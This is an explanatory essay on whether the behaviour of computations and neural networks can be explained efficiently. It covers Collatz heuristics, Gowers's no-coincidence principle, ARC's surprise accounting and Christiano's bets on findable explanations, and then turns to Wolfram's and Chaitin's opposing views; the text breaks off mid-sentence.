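# Can explanations of what computations do be found efficiently? The argument from the history of mathematics

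## What it means to explain a computation

A computation follows fixed rules but can still surprise the person who wrote them. Sometimes there is a reason for the surprising behaviour, meaning some feature of the rules from which it follows. Mathematicians, computer scientists and people who study neural networks disagree about whether there is always such a reason, and about how much work it takes to find one. Paul Christiano, the computer scientist who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, bets that explaining a computation's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour. The history of mathematics is one of his reasons for hope. Others think that some computations have no explanation, or have one that no practical search would find.

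### The Collatz rule

Consider a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this with each result. Starting at 7 gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26 and 13. Nine steps later the sequence reaches 1, and from then on it repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. Starting at 27, the numbers reach 9,232 and take 111 steps to get to 1. Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937, and computers have since tried every starting number up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹, and found that all of them lead to 1. Yet nothing in the procedure specifies that it should reach 1, and it makes every odd number bigger. What would count as explaining why these sequences all reach 1?

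One candidate explanation uses only the odd numbers in a sequence. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so at least one halving follows. Half of all even numbers become odd after one halving, a quarter need exactly two, an eighth exactly three, and so on, so the average is 1·½ + 2·¼ + 3·⅛ + … = 2 halvings. If the even numbers in a sequence behave, in this respect, like even numbers picked at random, then from one odd number to the next the value is multiplied by about 3 and typically divided by 2² = 4. The net factor is 3/4 (a geometric average, which is the right kind for repeated multiplication), and a number that repeatedly shrinks by a quarter ends up small. In the sequence from 7, the odd numbers are 7, 11, 17, 13, 5 and 1, with five triplings and eleven halvings, which gives an average factor of about 0.68.

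If we replace the 3 with a 5, the same calculation gives 5/4, so most sequences should grow without limit. *Stochastic Models for the 3x+1 and 5x+1 Problems* (Kontorovich and Lagarias, 2009) compares the two rules using random models of this kind. Mathematicians can analyse the models rigorously, but the results are still only predictions about the rules themselves.

The argument is good, but it isn't a proof, because each number in a sequence is determined by the one before it rather than picked at random. It doesn't rule out a starting number far beyond 2⁷¹ whose sequence keeps reaching even numbers that can be halved only once, and so grows forever. It doesn't rule out loops either. If we change the rule to "triple and subtract one", the average factor is still 3/4, but 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, and never reaches 1.

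As of December 2026, the conjecture that every starting number reaches 1 is still open. Lagarias (2021), in *The 3x+1 Problem*, called it "completely out of reach of present day mathematics", though partial results keep appearing. In September 2026 Lech Mazur released a manuscript through ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work together on mathematics, with a computer-checked proof that some fixed positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. This is still far from a proof for all starting numbers. The constant is very close to the one expected from the 3/4 argument. Going from one odd number to the next takes about three steps, one tripling and two halvings, so reaching 1 from n should take about 3 / ln(4/3) ≈ 10.43 times ln n steps.

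### Proofs and heuristic arguments

A *phenomenon* is a regularity in what a computation does that would be surprising if nothing in the computation's structure produced it. For example, the Collatz sequences from more than 10²¹ starting numbers all reach 1. An *explanation* is an account of the structure from which one can derive the phenomenon, at least approximately. A *proof* makes its conclusion certain, and anyone can check each of its steps by fixed rules. A *heuristic argument* gives a best estimate by treating quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation, and new facts can overturn it. On these definitions, the 3/4 argument explains why Collatz sequences tend to come down, although it proves nothing about any particular sequence.

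The default step in such arguments has a name, which comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Suppose one has estimates for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and no idea how they relate. The presumption of independence is to estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and to revise if a connection turns up. The three do not present this as a discovery. Number theorists have long worked this way, and Terence Tao had written down much the same principle in 2012.

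The standard illustration is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, the chance of both is 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N and infinitely many in all. This estimate needs correcting because the events are not independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small divisors lower the estimate a little, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30 per cent. None of this requires a proof of the twin prime conjecture. But the same reasoning also gives a first estimate of N/(ln N)² for pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

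Christiano and colleagues also work through a mistake that is harder to spot, in estimating how many solutions a³ + b³ = c³ has in positive whole numbers. If one counts the cubes and presumes independence, one expects about three solutions with numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in total. A search up to a million finds none. Under the heuristic, this had about a 5 per cent chance of happening, so it is suspicious but not conclusive. The heuristic does not account for an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, then, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from one to zero.

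The episode is unusual, though it looks like a serious warning. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The same style of counting gives infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and this time it was right. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest example, 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

A heuristic argument can therefore go wrong through bad luck, as when a stretch of numbers happens to hold fewer twin primes than average, or because the person who made it missed some structure. The argument's probabilities account only for luck. When a heuristic argument gives probability 1, as it did for the cubes, that figure assumes no relevant structure was missed. There is also no rulebook that separates good heuristic arguments from spurious ones the way formal logic separates proofs from non-proofs. Christiano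 and colleagues listed six properties that such a rulebook should have and knew of no candidate that had them all.

### Sampling and mechanistic estimates

An easier way to learn that Collatz sequences come down is to try a few thousand. *Sampling* means estimating what a computation does by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. A *mechanistic estimate* is deduced from the computation's structure, without extrapolating from sampled runs.

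Estimating how often a program does something can take far fewer runs if you understand its structure than if you only sample its output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contains a simple case. Suppose a program raises an alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The alarm then goes off on one input in 10¹⁸, and someone who only observes the output needs roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that frequency. Someone who has looked inside and seen the three conditions can estimate the frequency of each with a few million runs, then multiply the results. Sampling still supplies the three frequencies, but the reduction in runs comes entirely from knowing that there are three conditions and that they are independent. A person who also understood why each condition is rare might need even fewer runs.

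Sampling and mechanistic estimation differ in more than the amount of computation they need. Suppose a program answers 0 or 1 on inputs of n bits, and a crude structural argument suggests that its average answer is close to 0. The program is then run on a hundred inputs and returns 1 every time. Sampling would now put the average close to 1. A strictly mechanistic estimate would move only from 0 to 100/2ⁿ, because the runs settle just those hundred inputs and give no structural grounds for supposing that the others are alike. This is a poor way to guess the truth, and Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand samples can be far more convincing than any heuristic argument. But they argue that the samples show that there is a reason for the result without showing what the reason is. Sampling works as well on a deliberately scrambled program as on a tidy one, and it doesn't require understanding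 either.

A mechanistic explanation reasons forward from the definition of a computation to its behaviour, whereas averaging over test inputs reasons back from observed behaviour to some unnamed cause. Randomness is not the difference, since a deterministic formula can pick the test inputs in a random-looking way, and the resulting average explains no more than one from random inputs. ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also does not require that people be able to read the explanation. The explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as opaque to a human reader, so long as an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates.

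### The no-coincidence principle

So far, people who looked for the reasons have found them. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, thinks that mathematicians rely on this as a general rule. His no-coincidence principle is that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

His main example is the digits of π. Mathematicians believe that π is normal, which means that every digit, every pair of digits and every longer string turns up as often as it would in a random sequence. They are nowhere near a proof. Nobody has even ruled out that from some point on all the digits of π are 0s and 1s. Why the confidence, then? Gowers gives an argument in two steps. If π had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it; and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias show within the first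 million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits and seen no sign of one. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the example round: if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of π instead of 10, one would expect somebody to be able to say why, perhaps without a proof, in a way that made the excess stop looking strange. (ARC has also recast the principle as a precise conjecture about circuits.)

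The second step is weaker, and Gowers himself gives a difficult case for it. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…. Anyone who had computed only twelve decimal places would have taken it for a whole number, but it is not. Advanced number theory explains the near miss by expanding the number into a series that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with terms that are all tiny. The case therefore counts against hasty extrapolation from digits but supports the no-coincidence principle, because what looked like a one-in-a-trillion coincidence has an explanation.

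Gowers's principle applies only to outrageous coincidences. He built a seven-digit number out of five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, estimated that it had a 7 per cent chance of being prime, and found that it was, but that coincidence is too mild to call for a reason. He also limits the principle to statements that are natural enough, because an ingenious person can make up a statement to fit any accident. The principle is a generalisation from mathematicians' experience, so it could have exceptions.

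He adds a stronger variant, which he first heard in some form from the number theorist Don Zagier: on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find the explanation. Zagier himself made a point about the opposite case, arguing that many problems in number theory are hard precisely because they ask for a proof that something happens just as one would expect. There may be nothing special for such a proof to use. Collatz seems to be a problem of this kind. Given the 3/4 argument, the descent to 1 is no longer a coincidence, and a failure to descend would need a reason. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* lists the Collatz conjecture beside the normality of π among facts that seem to arise from an absence of structure, which is notoriously hard to prove. (For natural generalisations of the Collatz problem, no algorithm can settle every case.)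 The lack of a proof after ninety years is therefore poor evidence that Collatz lacks an explanation.

### Surprise accounting

How much of a coincidence does an explanation have to remove before it counts as a good one? The same ARC post offers a way to keep score, in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row come to 10 bits. The score of an explanation is

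total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term is there to prevent cheating. An explanation that itself depends on a string of lucky accidents has only moved the mystery somewhere else.

ARC tests this on a small circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves take the same 8 inputs, and one last gate joins them. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the inputs, even though it looks random.

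| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and so do the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The first thing to explain is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate might have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75). The NOT gates in the two halves are also related at 15 matching places. In the first layer, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other lacks one, and in every later layer either both halves have one or neither does. This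 makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Finally, in all 7 pairs of matching AND and OR gates, one half has an AND where the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws (the opposite of "A and B" is "not A, or not B"), the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always gives TRUE and no surprise is left.

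In this instance the best explanation is also a proof, but that is not always the case. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input, ARC would not expect anyone to do better than to treat the output as random. A proof can also be a poor explanation. Checking all 256 settings one after another would rigorously establish the behaviour of the circuit in this example, but would not help explain it. Christiano and colleagues, who sketched an early form of the scoring rule, remark that each line of such a proof seems to work out by coincidence, so the reader ends up with as many coincidences as before.

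The weak point is the first column of figures. ARC could assign a figure to each observation because it had built the circuit, drawing the top half at random and then copying its negation, and so knew that there was almost certainly nothing more to find. For a computation of unknown origin, somebody has to decide what counts as a lucky accident within an explanation. The 2022 paper uses only the explanation's length as a stand-in for that judgment, and considers it too crude.

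In the third row, describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves slightly more than 15, a net gain of 0.08 bits. A person searching for a short explanation through small improvements would have had almost no encouragement to continue, even though the next observation saved 84 bits.

### Two claims

The *existence claim* is that every surprising computational phenomenon has an explanation of manageable length. The *findability claim* is that finding the explanation takes not much more work than finding the phenomenon did. Gowers's principle, if it carries over to computations, supports the existence claim. Its variant, that greater coincidences are easier to explain on average, gives some support to the findability claim, but it is much weaker than a bound on the work required.

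One can accept the existence claim and reject the findability claim. Suppose somebody takes a circuit that always outputs TRUE for a simple reason and scrambles it, so that it computes the same thing but nobody can make out how. The reason still exists, and the person who scrambled the circuit could write it down in a few lines. A stranger who has only the scrambled circuit would have to undo the scrambling first, which might take infeasibly long. Whether this refutes the findability claim depends on whose time one counts, since the scrambler already knew the explanation when producing the scrambled circuit. ARC separates the two claims in its work on neural networks. The first is that a short explanation exists for any setting of the network's parameters, and the second is that some procedure can build the explanation in about the time it took to train the network.

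A neural network comes from an automatic search through possible settings, so nobody wrote down the reasons for what it does. If the existence claim fails for such networks, some of their behaviour has no reason short enough to state. If only the findability claim fails, the reasons exist, but people who want to know in advance how a network will act in some rare situation may never have enough computing power to find them.

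## The first view: explaining a behaviour costs little more than finding it

Christiano has made two arguments for the findability claim. In 2022 he argued that if a search can find a network that behaves in some way, a similar search running beside it should find out why. In 2026 he relied more on what mathematicians have achieved over the centuries. He presents neither argument as a proof, and he gives the claim a less than 50% chance of being true for neural networks.

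### Explanation as a search problem

The earlier version is in ARC's 2022 post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. ARC planned at the time to define explanations formally, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. He had "no simple intuitive story" for the second, and considered it the main technical risk.

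Christiano is hopeful partly because he doesn't need to be able to read an explanation, whereas most people who study the insides of neural networks want one they can read. He gives a caricature in which a network predicts what a camera will show, and one of its neurons is active when the network predicts that a person will be in front of the camera. Once somebody has found that neuron, it is easy to explain why the network often predicts faces. The neuron fires in situations where one would expect a person to be there, and when it fires, a face appears. Nearly all the work went into finding the neuron. Real networks probably don't have such a convenient neuron, but if the same information is spread over thousands of neurons in some complicated way, the explanation can refer to all of them.

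Suppose ARC had its formal definition, and with it a verifier, an algorithm that checks a proposed explanation. Finding explanations would then be a well-posed search problem, in which you propose a candidate, compute how good it is, and keep it if it is better than the last one. Some searches like this are too hard to be practical, such as guessing the key to a cipher, but training a neural network is also a search of this kind, and it works. People could use the same methods to search for explanations and compare how much computation the two searches take.

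Nobody has such a verifier, and the whole argument is conditional on one.

### From random search to gradient descent

The simplest hope is that an explanation has no more parameters than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Christiano hopes that 175 billion numbers, a generous limit, are enough to explain a simple fact about its behaviour, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile".

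If somebody finds a network by trying random settings, each n bits long, and only one of the 2ⁿ settings works, the search takes something like 2ⁿ tries. An explanation of n bits or fewer is one of roughly 2ⁿ candidates, so finding it takes about as many tries. Searching for the explanation is then no slower than searching for the network, provided that checking an explanation takes no longer than testing a network.

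The proviso is an assumption, and the argument also needs a second, less obvious one. Usually many settings of a network will do the job, so a random search succeeds long before it has tried 2ⁿ of them. If one setting in 2⁴⁰ works, about a trillion tries are enough, even when each setting takes a billion bits to write down. But a billion-bit explanation might be the only good one, and a random search for it would not finish in any practical amount of time. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise about length alone. Good explanations would also have to be about as common among candidate explanations as good networks are among candidate networks, and Christiano gives no argument that they are.

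Nobody trains networks by pure guessing. A *local search* starts from some network, tries small random changes, keeps one that improves performance, and repeats. Christiano applies the argument about length to each step of this search. Suppose we have a good explanation of the network after N steps. Step N + 1 changes the network slightly. If updating the explanation requires a change no larger than the change to the network, then finding the update should take no more tries than finding the change to the network. Repeating this for every step would turn an explanation of the untrained network into an explanation of the trained one.

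This argument has the form of a proof by induction, but the base case and the inductive step are both still missing. The base case is a network with random parameters, which has no learned structure, so one needs a way to estimate its behaviour without any explanation. ARC has since worked on this problem, with some success on simple kinds of network. The step from N to N + 1 is harder, because a small change to the network might require a large change to the explanation. For example, training might build elaborate machinery whose output the network multiplies by zero. If that one parameter then moves off zero, the machinery starts to affect the network's behaviour, and an explanation that ignored it must be extended to cover it. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that local search keeps only changes that help, so it could build elaborate machinery that does nothing in the meantime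 only by luck.

The circuit from the discussion of surprise accounting raises a similar worry, because a local search for its explanation would probably have stalled. But the stepwise argument covers only networks that a local search has found, and no local search found that circuit. When a local search does find a network, we know that at every step some small change improved the network immediately. Christiano assumes that some small change to the explanation then improves the explanation immediately too. This is a reasonable hope, but he gives no general reason why the second should follow from the first.

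In practice, people train neural networks with versions of gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's errors and then adjusts all the parameters together. Christiano says this is more complicated to analyse, but he finds it "very plausible" that the argument can handle gradient descent if it can handle local search. He doesn't take the matter further. Gradient descent works well only if a partly right answer scores a little better than a wrong one. Engineers have spent decades making this true of neural networks, but nobody has yet specified how to score explanations.

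Still, the way networks are trained is some encouragement. Thirty years ago, nobody could have explained how a network with limited capacity would come to memorise some facts, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and derive others from something more general, such as that apples fall and pears fall. Nobody ever wrote a rule for this. Designers chose a measure of error, gradient descent reduced it, and the networks balanced memorising and deriving well enough to work. ARC hopes that the right measure for explanations would settle the corresponding questions in the same way. The comparison is limited, because predictions can be checked directly against data, while there is no such test for explanations until somebody defines one.

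### Gliders

Christiano doesn't ultimately believe that explanations are always smaller than models. His counterexample is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Stating the game takes perhaps 200 bits. But a correlation in how the grid behaves may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, and it can take 250 bits to specify which of those cells are alive. The explanation is then longer than the description of the game. The gap can grow without limit, because patterns can get larger while the rules stay the same.

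The stepwise argument does not help here, because a search that found the rules of the game one bit at a time would finish after 200 bits without having come across any pattern of 250 cells.

To see how one might find such an explanation anyway, it helps to take a much smaller pattern, the glider, which has five live cells:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

In the Game of Life, a glider in empty space reappears in the same shape every four steps, one cell to the right and one cell down. Christiano (2022), in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, places two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal of the grid. Each sensor records at every step whether its cell is alive. A glider that crosses A on its way down the diagonal reaches B after 25 × 4 = 100 steps.

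Some scientists see only the sensor readings and don't know about the grid. They notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. In Christiano's made-up figures, each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps, so chance alone would produce this pair of firings on 0.0001 per cent of steps. The pair actually occurs on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model to reproduce the readings. The model fills a large grid at random with one cell in ten alive, runs the game for 1,000 steps and reads off the two cells. The task is to explain why it produces so many pairs.

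One can start by assuming that every cell is independent of its neighbours. The chance that a given cell is alive then falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent after one step, to about 0.75 per cent after two, and soon to almost zero. This estimate is poor because neighbouring cells are strongly correlated after the first step and some clumps stay alive forever. It also treats A and B as unrelated, so it does not explain the surplus of pairs.

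Accounting for gliders raises the predicted rate of pairs. At each cell of the random grid, the probability of finding the five cells of a glider is about 0.004 per cent, and the path ahead of the glider is probably clear. Running the rules on those five cells shows that the glider crosses A and then, 100 steps later, B. Christiano concludes that pairs should occur on about 0.004 per cent of steps, which is forty times the rate from coincidence and within a factor of three of the observed rate. The argument is simple, but it leaves out gliders that form later in the run. Christiano says it would be easy to improve.

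But a person who already knew about gliders supplied that argument, and an automatic search would have to discover them. Christiano argues that it could, because gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. At a frequency of 0.004 per cent, there is about one glider for every 25,000 cells, so a grid of a million cells starts with about 40. A search could generate small random patches, run the rules on each for a few steps and look for anything that travels. It would find a glider after covering some tens of thousands of cells, which takes far less computation than a single run of the model, where a million cells are simulated for 1,000 steps.

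The same reasoning applies to the pattern of 250 cells. A typical arrangement of that many cells would practically never arise by chance, so it couldn't cause a noticeable correlation. If the pattern does arise often, because many starting positions lead to it, a search that runs random starting positions will find it too. This is the best part of the 2022 case, because the frequency that makes the correlation noticeable also makes its explanation easier to find.

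The search looks at random patches, but the conclusion that a glider crosses both sensors comes from applying the rules to five cells, not from averaging sampled sensor readings. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer explicitly allows using randomness this way, to choose which parts of a system to examine closely.

With this fix, finding an explanation may take more work than finding the model, but still less than finding *and running* it. The difference is large for the Game of Life, because its rules are tiny but simulating them takes a lot of work. The fix also depends on being able to test one piece at a time. A single glider accounts for its own share of the correlation, so a search can identify it as useful on its own. If the correlation came from ten patterns that mattered only in combination, a search could find every one of them and discard them all.

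Christiano grants that his discussion "elides many complexities", but he makes clear that his argument depends on a conjecture about how much computation it takes to find explanations. If somebody formalises explanations, finding them becomes a search problem, and if that search takes less computation than finding and running the model, one can learn explanations alongside models. In support of the conjecture, he says only that it looks plausible and that ARC had not found a clear counterexample. He had no strong argument for the worst case, and he expected ARC to spend closer to 30 per cent of its research on the problem than 70. He went on partly because a precise definition of explanation would give other people who study networks something to aim at, even if ARC never solved the search problem.

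### Two bets

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director and restated the case in *Returning to ARC*. He writes that ARC's plan rests on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding good explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is feasible. The first is the existence claim, and the second is the findability claim applied to networks.

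Christiano bases the first bet on people's experience with computational experiments. They simulate billiard balls on a table, test a search method on random logic problems, or count how often random numbers are prime. They try to predict the result by analysing the computation, and the result often surprises them. For example, the balls might drift to one side of the table, or a method that should have worked 1 per cent of the time might work 99 per cent of the time. Christiano writes that in "essentially every case" people have eventually understood enough for the analysis to agree approximately with the experiment. He cites Gowers's no-coincidence principle, and adds that physicists have no name for the idea but will keep assigning graduate students to a surprising result until it makes sense.

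Neural networks are so far the exception. We can count how many randomly generated mathematics problems a language model solves (Christiano's example is GPT-5.6), but nobody can predict that count by analysing the network. Christiano thinks this is because a network with trillions of parameters is much more complex than anything mathematicians have tried to analyse, though it is still a computation like the others. He believes this first bet is very likely to be right.

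He calls the second claim, that explaining a phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it, "much riskier". He bases it on the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours. The hope is that it could also find the explanations, if people knew how to set up the search. He thinks the history gives "some reasons to be optimistic", but he still puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

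The words "by hand" matter because they make the comparison fair. The failure to explain neural networks after years of study doesn't yet count against the bet, because researchers have been trying to explain, largely by hand, networks that computers found by search. If a search took thousands of chips and several months to find a network, the bet allows a comparable amount of computing for the explanation, and nobody has yet known how to use that much computing for this.

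A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it should let you predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. If both players are neural networks, gradient descent would learn the explanations of both, just as it learned the networks. If the opponent is a handwritten program, somebody would also have to write part of the explanation by hand, and he conjectures that this would be not much harder than designing the program.

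Christiano describes the second bet as a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the effort of finding phenomena and the effort of explaining them grow as the phenomena get more complex. This description is useful because it shows how far the argument must extrapolate from the historical record, which consists of phenomena that people found with human effort. Suppose the number of days needed to explain a phenomenon were the square of the number needed to find it. Something found in three days would take nine days to explain, which wouldn't seem odd, but something found in a million days would take a trillion. It would be hard to tell from a long record of small cases whether this was true or whether the two amounts of effort stayed close together. The argument must also extend from people to gradient descent. A mathematician who finds a pattern often half understands it already, whereas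 gradient descent can find a behaviour without anyone understanding it at all. Whether the record is as good as Christiano says, and whether it is a fair sample, depends on the historical cases.

Another reader said the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". He didn't say why, but the wording of the bet suggests a reason. The bet covers only phenomena that a search has already found, and it allows roughly as much work to explain them as the search took, whereas P = NP would cover every problem with checkable solutions, including those nobody has made any progress on.

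### One explanation for a whole network

For some years ARC imagined an estimator G(X | π). It would take a quantity X, such as how often a network solves a certain kind of problem, and an explanation π, and return a best estimate of X. But a network has endlessly many behaviours, most of them of no interest, so anyone searching for explanations with limited resources would still have had to choose which behaviours to explain.

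In 2026 Christiano described a different design, with a whole family of estimators:

G_m(X | π)

Here m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If X comes from something random, such as an untrained network, the estimates should be good even when π is empty. If X comes from a trained network, π has to supply the structure that training put there. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters. Given this π, the estimator should do as well on typical questions about the trained network as it does with an empty π on questions about random networks.

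π therefore contains the structure, and how much of the endless unstructured detail is covered depends on how much computation is used. In the glider example, π would describe how five cells in a certain arrangement travel along the diagonal. A larger m would let the estimator account more carefully for debris on the path and for gliders that form late. The estimate should then move from 0.004 per cent towards the observed 0.01 per cent without any change to the explanation.

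The restriction to typical questions excludes those whose answers are unusual by chance. There are 2ⁿ possible questions of n bits, and with that many, some will have such answers. If we ask a million questions (about 20 bits' worth) about details in which a network has no structure, about one of the answers should look like a one-in-a-million coincidence, which no general account of the network would predict. Christiano therefore allows up to n further bits of advice for a very specific question of n bits. A question that fits on a page takes some tens of thousands of bits, so this extra advice is small compared with a trillion parameters.

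ARC uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the half of the design that concerns random networks, and treats the principle as a partly formal statement of the belief behind its research. As Winer words it, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. Christiano reports a stronger claim, a "bold conjecture" that for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

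For trained networks, ARC plans to get π by watching the training. Winer describes a pipeline that detects structure as training adds it to the network, turns it into advice, and feeds the advice to an estimator. The estimator then gives the probability of something one cares about, such as a catastrophic failure, and one trains the network to lower that probability. Studying only the finished network might not be enough, because it might be like the scrambled circuit, which a stranger can't unscramble but which someone who watched the whole scrambling doesn't need to.

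It is much less clear what the advice would look like. Winer's best guess is some form of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce AlphaZero's network exactly. That program is in one sense a complete and tiny explanation, but to use it you would have to run the training again. Winer therefore suggests that the advice could be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow one and continuing with longer, faster ones. The example also affects how to read the 2022 premise, because a description smaller than the network certainly exists for a network like this, and the difficulty is finding one that is quick to use.

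Winer calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He means problems where somebody has to identify structure and use it, which is the part the findability claim is about. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The new design is stricter than the old one in one respect. ARC used to think that it might take some facts as given, for example that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. Christiano now says that in a purely computational setting everything needs an explanation. Given a chess program and its opponent, ARC should be able to work out from their structure how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. The only facts that ARC may take from observation are *empirical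 regularities*, which a model has learned from its data and whose causes lie in the world outside it. This makes the bet easier to lose, because if ARC can't explain a network that plays chess or sorts numbers, it can't blame the failure on a brute fact about the world.

### The odds and the time left

Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching all of its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently; to do the same for models trained on real-world data, separating what a model has learned about its environment from its internal machinery; and to use the explanations to make estimates as good as ARC wants, including answers to questions that sampling could never settle. The 10 per cent is not his probability for the findability claim, which could be true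 even if ARC runs out of time or never works out how to set up the search.

He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. *Returning to ARC* was online by early August 2026, so that period ends between the beginning and the summer of 2027. ARC's test is whether a method scales as well as training does, and it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't. He says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

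Little published since then changes this assessment. On 12 November the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's, from June. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, but his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) is about the danger of losing control of AI systems and adds nothing to the argument about explanations. He was more specific about the deadline in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), from mid-November, where he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. On that estimate, there is a real chance that ARC will have only months left once it learns whether the second bet is any good.

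## The second view: some computations have no explanation to find

Christiano thinks that every computational phenomenon very likely has an explanation, and that the main risk is failing to find it. People who hold the second view think that some computations have no explanation, in the sense that no account of why they do what they do is much shorter than a record of the whole run. If they are right, more computing power would not help explain these computations.

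### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist whose company makes the software Mathematica, has argued for something like this since the 1980s. His standard example, Rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells, all at the same time. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, the successive colours of that cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The sequence looks so much like coin tosses that Mathematica used the rule to generate random numbers.

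Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out its state after many steps with much less effort than running all the steps. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position a thousand years from now without calculating its position on the days in between. Wolfram knows of no such shortcut for Rule 30, but he has no proof that none exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

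Wolfram extended the idea to trained systems in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He replaced neural networks with much simpler models, such as grids in which each cell follows one of a few fixed rules, and trained them by changing rules at random and keeping the changes that didn't make performance worse. The models learned their tasks, but he found nothing in them that resembled a mechanism a person would design. He concluded that simple rules already produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, and that training picks out a piece that happens to do the job rather than constructing a mechanism. The publisher's description of the essay adds that this may be why "some successes resist explanation".

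This is limited evidence against Christiano, because Wolfram looked for mechanisms that a person could recognise, which ARC does not require. Still, if a grid works only because a search kept trying until something worked, there may be nothing else to explain.

### Facts that are true for no reason

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has a stronger case, because his rests on a theorem. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program eventually stops if each of its bits is chosen by a coin toss, in a programming language where every program marks its own end. Each binary digit of Ω has a definite value, but Chaitin proved that a mathematical theory whose axioms take N bits to write down can determine at most N + c digits, where c is a constant that depends on the language. Determining a thousand more digits takes about a thousand more bits of axioms, which is no better than assuming the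 answers.

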